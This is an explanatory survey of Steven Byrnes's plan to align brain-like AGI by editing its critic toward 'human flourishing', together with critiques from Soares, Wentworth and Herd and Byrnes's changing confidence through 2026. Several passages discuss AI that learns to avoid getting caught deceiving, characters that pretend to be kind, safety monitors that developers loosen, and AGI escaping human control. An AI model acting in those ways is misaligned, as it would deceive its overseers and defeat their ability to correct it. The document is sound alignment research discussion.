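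One reader pointed out that the two terms suggest a middle point that avoids both problems, when an AGI could have both at once. Byrnes doesn't think programmers can solve this by stopping training early, as they might to keep an ordinary model from fitting noise in its data. Stopping early would work if the AGI learned the intended desire first and the loopholes later. But he expects it to learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because getting caught immediately affects how people behave.

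### Why people expect "flourishing" to hold up

These worries can look exaggerated because people seem able to apply the word "flourishing" to almost any scenario. Byrnes thinks people give this impression because they habitually consult their own innate reactions, as described earlier. "Flourishing" works partly like "firm" in the joke "I am firm, you are obstinate", where the choice of word mostly expresses approval.

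The AGI has no such reactions to consult. When a plan fits some associations of flourishing but not others, Byrnes can imagine the AGI forming a preference almost at random, disliking every option and doing nothing, or building new, clearer concepts that start with zero valence and becoming indifferent to the people they describe. He expects fairly blatant failures, while others expect an AGI that goes wrong gradually, or a future that is good but falls short of what it could have been. He admits his own expectation is more of a "vibe" than a crisp argument.

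Language models are an obvious counterexample, since they can give sensible answers about whether a strange science-fiction society is flourishing. Byrnes replies that such cases aren't truly unfamiliar to them, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He is thinking of situations about as unfamiliar as the modern world would be to an ancient Egyptian.

A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* doubted that Claude's moral intuitions are worse than human instincts. Claude already reasons in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions that must come from its training. For most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, not even people who saw slaves suffer every day. The commenter thought that much of the improvement since then had come through culture and deliberate reasoning, which an AI can learn from text.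 People don't extrapolate reliably either, since an ancient Egyptian would probably think modern morality is pretty bad.

Byrnes conceded that he might have been thinking about this part "kinda wrong". He thinks today's language models are basically fine, mainly because they learn by imitating people. But he expects a different kind of AI that doesn't learn this way to replace them. Even if AIs keep learning by imitation, he expects reinforcement learning to matter more, and competition to favour AIs that are more aggressive and more willing to bend rules. He also thinks people absorb culture because innate drives make them want to.

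The objection weakens the claim that only a creature with human instincts can judge new moral cases well, but it helps the plan less than it may seem to. A brain-like AGI that had read enough might accurately predict what people would say about simulated humanity. But the edit attaches valence to the AGI's concept of flourishing, not to people's verdicts about it. If the two differed, the AGI would know that people were horrified and go ahead anyway.

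In the comments on Post 14, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, defended a way of using such predictions, arguing that an AI only needs to model human reasoning well enough to work out what people would value. Byrnes asked how someone who had never heard of *ems*, digital copies of human minds, would decide whether to care about them. He said they would look for analogies, perhaps read some philosophy and keep checking their own reactions. Byrnes didn't think anyone could separate this process from the rest of human thinking. Wentworth expected, though not confidently, that the part that produces values could be separated.

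### Possible remedies

The AGI could be made cautious when its concepts break down, and Byrnes is fairly hopeful that a simple monitor could detect this. Its Thought Assessors might become uncertain or disagree in new ways, or its prediction error might swing between positive and negative as it considers different aspects of a plan. The monitor could then force the plan's valence below zero. An AGI that sometimes freezes as a result is fairly harmless, except in an emergency such as flying a burning aeroplane, and it could still help to design a safer successor. But if every ambitious plan sets off the monitor, the AGI's makers will reduce its caution until it does something useful, and nobody knows whether the remaining caution will be enough.

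The monitor could also refer doubtful cases to people. In one version, it shuts the AGI down at each such case and prints out the AGI's neural activity, and programmers work out what the AGI was considering and assign a valence themselves. Byrnes doubts that interpretability will be good enough for this. When a classifier can't classify an image confidently, people can look at the image, but an AGI's thought may not be in a form they can inspect.

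An AGI that *wants* to ask people could use its full intelligence to explain the problem to them. But "ask people when in doubt" is another fuzzy concept. The AGI would have to decide how to apply it when its supervisor is drunk or dead, or when the wording of a question would determine the answer. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has argued that a helpful AGI would keep correcting itself towards what people want. Byrnes is doubtful, because the AGI's idea of what it means for people to want something could also drift, which would change the standard it uses to correct itself.

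Programmers might avoid the difficulty by choosing a concept that isn't fuzzy. Wentworth looks for *natural abstractions*, concepts that summarise information found in many places. "Daytime" is an example, because light readings taken all over a town rise and fall together. Another commenter on Post 14 proposed forcing the AGI to describe the world as objects in three-dimensional space, so that programmers could define things like solar-cell efficiency exactly. The commenter said that this AGI probably wouldn't count ems as people unless someone programmed it to.

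Byrnes doesn't think the search for a suitable concept is obviously doomed, but he knows of none that meets all the conditions. The concept must stay precise in every future the AGI could bring about, and be safe for a powerful AGI to pursue single-mindedly. Pursuing it must also help society withstand other, rogue AGIs.

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Byrnes examines some of the most promising candidates. People say that Bob manipulated Ahmed when they trace Ahmed's action to Bob's will instead of Ahmed's own. Byrnes argues that this judgment relies on the mistaken idea that a person's will has no earlier causes. The better an AGI can predict how upbringing, biology and conversation shape what Ahmed wants, the less sense the distinction makes. More learning would therefore undermine the concept meant to restrain the AGI.

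Byrnes also finds problems with the substitutes he considers. A rule against changing what people want would forbid telling them important facts. An AGI with no interest in what people end up believing would be bad at explaining new things to them. People manage to be helpful using the same muddled concepts, but those who get good at influencing others tend to call it inspiration or leadership. Byrnes fears an AGI would do the same.

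Wentworth replied that a general intelligence probably solves problems by passing parts of them to modules within itself. He argued that the system would fail if these modules kept overwriting one another's goals, so any working AGI must contain some form of non-manipulation that researchers could discover. He admitted he couldn't say what it was.

Byrnes doubted that minds divide so neatly. He gave the example of someone drying a sweater before an evening out, who keeps the evening in mind and won't ruin the sweater to get it dry. Wentworth answered that people often do lose sight of a goal while working on part of it. Byrnes agreed, but said that they later notice, feel bad and learn to do better. That correction depends partly on updating desires, which the lock restricts.

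Human compassion suggests a more selective way to protect a desire from further learning. According to Byrnes, people learn what to feel compassion for mainly when others are physically present, and that learning pauses when they are alone. They can therefore feel compassion for distant strangers without unlearning it whenever neglecting a stranger has no consequences for them. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers starting with innate drives like this in an AGI, which would then have its own reactions to consult in new cases. Byrnes worries about this approach too. If the AGI also wanted people to feel as much pleasure as possible, it might respect social norms at every step while gradually shifting them until people accepted a future of nothing but bliss.

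## How Byrnes and others have judged and used the plan since 2023

In his original post, *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023), Byrnes states the emergency the plan is meant for, explains the edit, then answers ten questions that a sceptic might ask. In six of the answers, he admits that he doesn't know. On whether the AGI might come to prefer its useful habits to human flourishing, he writes: "I guess that could happen. It also might not."

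This gave critics specific steps to challenge. Only one of the ten answers, on whether the AGI would deceive itself, is an unqualified no, and it started one of the two long arguments in the comments. The other argument was about when the plan should be used and whether dangerous AI will be brain-like at all. Later posts on the forum linked to the plan at least eleven times. By December 2025, Byrnes was using it in *My AGI safety research* as his example of "Plan Type 1", which covers any attempt to install a desire directly, whether to be subservient, follow the law or invent a better solar cell.

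Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, from July 2026, take the same exercise further. He assumes that one group already has a working but ruthless AGI, that others are at most a year or two behind, and that attempts to pause AI development have failed. He tests each candidate motive against three constraints: programmers have to be able to install it, it has to help protect the world from the next group's badly built AGI, and people have to be willing to go along with it. The 2023 post deals almost entirely with the first constraint. It doesn't explain how an AGI that wants human flourishing would deal with a rival, or why people would agree to let it.

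### Soares and Wentworth

Nate Soares is roughly 90% confident that developers would get nowhere near an intended goal. This is hard to argue with in general terms, but applied to a specific procedure it implies that some step will fail, and a reader can ask which one. The disagreement also bears on some people's worry that alignment research could increase the risk of vast future suffering, since a universe of molecular squiggles would at least contain nobody to suffer. Byrnes doesn't expect squiggles by default. He thinks the obvious plan has a decent chance of producing a future with many sentient beings, "for better or worse".

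About a week after the plan appeared, Soares published the essay "Deep Deceptiveness". He argued that training an AI to avoid deceptive thoughts wouldn't be enough, because an AI that is good at solving problems in general can reach the same result by routes its training never marked as deceptive. Byrnes linked to his plan in several comments under the essay between 21 and 24 March. He summarised his objection in the 2026 notes, saying that Soares treats the motive against deception as stupid and short-sighted while letting the AI's other goals draw on its full intelligence. An AI that really disliked deceiving people could use the same intelligence to notice where its reasoning was heading and stop.

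Byrnes has a point, but only about an AI that has such a dislike. An AI that wants nothing except human flourishing would lie whenever lying seemed likely to help. The plan in the 2023 post lets programmers install more than one desire, so they could add a desire to be honest, but that brings back the first-person problem. In 2026 Byrnes was still arguing both sides of whether a goal about the future would gradually weaken a motive such as honesty. He concluded that this could happen in practice, but that he had been wrong to think the problem unsolvable in principle.

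John Wentworth disagrees with Byrnes about where to make the edit. In 2022 he proposed an approach often called retargeting the search. Researchers would look inside a trained network for a search process that has emerged there, find the part that represents its goal, and point that part at a concept people choose. Byrnes and Wentworth would both use a concept the AI has already learned. But Wentworth expects the goal to be learned too, so researchers would have to find it, while Byrnes expects programmers to know where the value function is because they built it.

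Byrnes's version is easier if he is right about the design, but otherwise it has nothing to edit. The Sokoban experiment described earlier gives Wentworth some support because nobody had designed that agent to plan. However, the researchers altered the agent's plans, not a goal behind them.

### Herd's more hopeful reading

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who works with Byrnes, was much more positive. In November 2023 he called it one of two plans that deserved far more attention, and said he had found no compelling argument that either would fail.

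Herd's main reason was that the plan requires little extra work. Researchers call the added effort and expense of making an AI safe its *alignment tax*. If the tax is low, developers might accept it without a treaty or regulator forcing them to. Byrnes's plan leaves ordinary training unchanged apart from one pause, and Herd thought the pause was realistic because deep networks improve fairly predictably as they train. He also described a quicker way to find the concept. Programmers ask the AGI to think about human flourishing, freeze it, and strengthen the connections between the active units and the critic. This avoids the need to label videos, but it works only if the AGI follows the instruction.

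Herd's other plan extends the idea to language-model agents, programs that repeatedly prompt a language model and feed its answers back to it. Such an agent has no critic to edit, so its makers write the goal into its instructions in plain language, and fresh copies of the model review its plans. Both plans rely on the AI's own understanding to define what it should pursue. Herd acknowledged that the second plan has its own problems, since the model might start playing a hostile character and its written reasoning might not match what it is really computing.

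Byrnes still put the chance of disaster at around 50%, even if the plans were as promising as he thought. He said they offered only a loose initial alignment, which further learning might undo. He also said they lacked detail, comparing them to the plan "we'll build a bridge of steel beams".

Herd also hesitated to publish because he worried that a promising but untested plan would give developers an excuse to go ahead at full speed, which could be disastrous if the plan failed. Byrnes has a similar worry. In a footnote to the 2026 notes, he begs readers not to start their own brain-like AGI project on the theory that they would be the careful ones, since he thinks many existing projects began that way. A company defending its project could more easily quote Herd's statement that he knows of no argument against the plan than Byrnes's post, which admits ignorance six times.

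### Do language models make the plan unnecessary?

The other long argument under the 2023 post began when a commenter wrote that language models seemed much easier to align than reinforcement learners, and that if so, OpenAI's haste in developing them might reduce the risk because the safer kind of AI would arrive first. Byrnes replied that a model trained only to predict text is probably less dangerous, but also too weak to be dangerous, and that he held these two beliefs for related reasons. Developers could turn language models into reinforcement learners, and he expected the resulting systems to be more capable and less safe. His plan might become more directly relevant the further developers went in that direction.

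The commenter then made a stranger argument, that a language model plays a character which may be more of an agent than the network underneath it. A kind character could therefore protect itself against the network, for instance by preparing training data that keeps it in control or by building a separate AI with its own values. What the network "really" wants would matter only if it affected behaviour.

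Byrnes asked how anyone could tell a kind character from one that was pretending. He imagined an AI that can edit itself and is either sincerely nice or secretly wants paperclips. If nobody is watching, the nice AI makes itself nicer and the other makes itself better at producing paperclips. If people are watching and understand everything they see, they have already solved the problem of deception. He added that characters can deceive too, since a novel about a kind woman and a novel about a villain posing as one could have identical text up to page 72. The commenter accepted that this was possible but had no opinion on whether the argument applied to model-based reinforcement learning.

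Byrnes guessed in the same exchange that language models would "hit a plateau" before they could threaten human survival. In December 2025 he repeated the guess in *My AGI safety research*, but conceded that "LLMs haven't plateaued yet." In June 2026 he withdrew the word "plateau", pointing out that chess engines get better every year but aren't going to take over the world. He said he had meant that language models would always be bad at certain important things, however good they became at others. He said this included models trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning, which had become the normal way to build them.

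AI models have become very good at some hard tasks. By August 2026, according to Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous 80-year-old problem in geometry. Anthropic had published two AI-derived results in cryptanalysis, the study of breaking codes, and OpenAI had published ten new mathematical results from its latest model.

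In the 2026 notes, Byrnes treats solving a famous mathematical problem as a feat that wouldn't matter, because it does nothing to stop somebody else's rogue AGI. Results like these don't refute him, but they make his guess about the limits of language models harder to accept. His argument for that guess, in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (July 2026), is that today's models owe most of their ability to imitating people. One reader took from the post that a model learns something from every token through imitation, whereas learning anything new through reinforcement learning takes orders of magnitude more tokens.

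Others doubt that the next kind of AI would be so different. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* treats AI designs as a family tree, running from the neural networks of the 1950s to the step-by-step reasoning of 2024, and asks how far back AGI would have to branch off. It argues that AGI would very likely still use neural networks and probably deep learning, so it might be a fairly close relative of today's chatbots. Some researchers are still pursuing the kind of AI Byrnes fears. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes work on AI that could learn from a small amount of experience, and names Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as the best-known advocate of loosely brain-inspired designs.

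The plan depends on a dangerous AI having a separate critic that programmers can edit. New mathematical results are no evidence about whether it will have one, and they can't show whether the edit would work. But they make it more likely that language models, or close relatives of them, will become dangerous first. If that happens, programmers would need something more like Herd's second plan.

Language models could also make the plan's scenario arrive sooner. The commenter who thought they were easier to align feared that the first impressive thing language models did might be to invent a different, misaligned kind of AI, most obviously one that uses model-based reinforcement learning. Byrnes expects people to do most of that inventing, with language models helping in roughly the way ordinary programming tools do. He estimates that this will take 5 to 25 years, but says it could take less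 time or more. Models that can settle an 80-year-old problem in geometry make the shorter end look more plausible.

### How Byrnes's confidence changed

| Date | Where | What he thought of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | The original post | No strong reason to expect either success or failure |
| By July 2024 | Post 14 | "Mildly skeptical", but he goes back and forth |
| August 2025 | The essay on over- and under-sculpting | Can be patched, but likely to fail when concepts shift |
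| December 2025 | *My AGI safety research* | "Severe issues", which may have no solution |
| January 2026 | Post 14, revised | Still "mildly skeptical" |
| July 2026 | *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* | "Much more pessimistic" about it than about social instincts |

The January 2026 entry probably doesn't show that Byrnes regained some confidence in the plan. The words "mildly skeptical" were already in the July 2024 version of Post 14, and his changelog describes the 2026 edits as minor. Where he did change his wording, he became less hopeful. In 2024 he was "pretty optimistic" that programmers could give an AGI a desire for human flourishing, and in 2026 he found it "pretty plausible". He had been "not convinced" that a helpful AGI's preferences would correct themselves if they drifted, and now he doesn't think they would.

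Even so, he has lost less confidence in the edit than in its results. In the 2026 notes, he still says he has ideas for making an AGI ruthlessly pursue certain targets, provided they are simple or concrete enough. But he doesn't know of a target that would be safe to pursue that way and also help against other AGIs. In both versions of Post 14, he is cautiously optimistic that an AGI devoted to human flourishing wouldn't torture people on a large scale, and he thinks it might either wipe out humanity or bring about a pretty awesome future.

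In December 2025, Byrnes's main complaint was that the plan clashes with continual learning and shifting concepts. He was also unnerved by such an "alien motivation system", unlike that of any agent that has ever existed, and thought the plan felt like "a hacky mess". He had already acknowledged most of this in the 2023 post. He changed his mind after spending much of 2025 looking for ways around these problems without finding one he trusted, and he doesn't cite any experiment as a reason.

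In July 2026 Byrnes also corrected a mistake that had made the plan look better. He had been associating an AGI whose desires stop updating early with one that isn't ruthless. He now thinks that stopping the updates early produces things like phobias and risk aversion, "not 'niceness'", which implies that locking in an AGI's single desire would not make it kind.

### A reward function based on social instincts

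Judging by their titles, none of the 20 posts Byrnes published between December 2025 and August 2026 is about improving the plan. He has instead focused on the alternative he was already working on in 2023, writing a reward function modelled on human social instincts and letting it shape the AGI's desires. He argues that at least a few people turn out wise and kind, and that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs presumably can too. If people can't, he reasons, humanity is lost anyway.

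The *Asterisk* essay on Byrnes's theory of the brain lends this approach some support, agreeing that alignment researchers can learn a lot from how the brain's steering system teaches its learning system.

Byrnes would build the reward function around two drives. *Sympathy Reward* makes the AGI feel good when it thinks someone it regards as a friend is happy, and bad when it thinks they are suffering. *Approval Reward* works the same way when the other person's feelings are about the AGI. He would leave out their counterparts for enemies, which make people enjoy an enemy's pain and want to pick fights.

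Sympathy Reward alone could produce an AGI that straps everyone to tables on heroin drips, and Approval Reward is meant to prevent this. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward develops into pride in people because they constantly imagine how they would look to someone they admire, so they come to care about being honest or respectful even when alone. In the comments on *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he said he hoped he hadn't implied that building an AGI with Approval Reward was definitely a great plan.

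His biggest concern, in *My AGI safety research*, is that these instincts may work only in an agent that runs at human speed and lives in a human society where nobody is too powerful. Those conditions would have to hold for as long as the AGI was running. The 2026 notes present his thinking on this as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed, but a superintelligence could think of lies that nobody would ever catch. The optimist answers that Byrnes hates being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet hardly minds annoying people when he is confident he is right, so his real motive must be pride in being honest.

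The optimist also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. Lee is only one politician, and by Byrnes's own account he never had absolute power, so his example is weak evidence about a machine that could overpower everyone. Byrnes concludes that decent motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the AGI acquires them in the right way.

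One way is to learn them from admired people, as someone might take up wine because his friends love it. Byrnes distrusts this approach for an AGI because it would probably learn to *seem* honest to the people whose approval it wanted. He prefers to start from something the AGI enjoys for its own sake. If it hates being confused and loves understanding things, it may come to take pride in being clear and truthful with others. He thinks he became scrupulous about honesty in roughly this way, and admits the idea may appeal to him partly because it is familiar.

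This approach still needs part of the 2023 plan. The reward function has to detect when the AGI is thinking about a person's feelings, so programmers have to find the AGI's concepts of human emotions. Byrnes leans towards letting the AGI watch a lot of YouTube and then using interpretability tools to locate and label those concepts, which is close to how he would have found "human flourishing". Here too, the labels can go out of date as the AGI learns more. The AGI might also apply its sympathy to the wrong things, caring as little about people as most people do about bacteria, or spending resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

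Byrnes's favourite use for such an AGI is as an adviser, which he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It would work out how the world could protect itself from rogue superintelligence, then tell people the answer even if they didn't want to hear it. He still says of this plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail". People might ignore good advice, especially if it called for something drastic.

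He also considers an AGI that would act on its own conclusions, which is closer to what the 2023 plan would create. He is fairly confident that a competent one could stop rogue AGIs. But it would almost certainly escape human control first, and its idea of a good future would then have to be right. If an adviser made mistakes, people might still have time to disagree.
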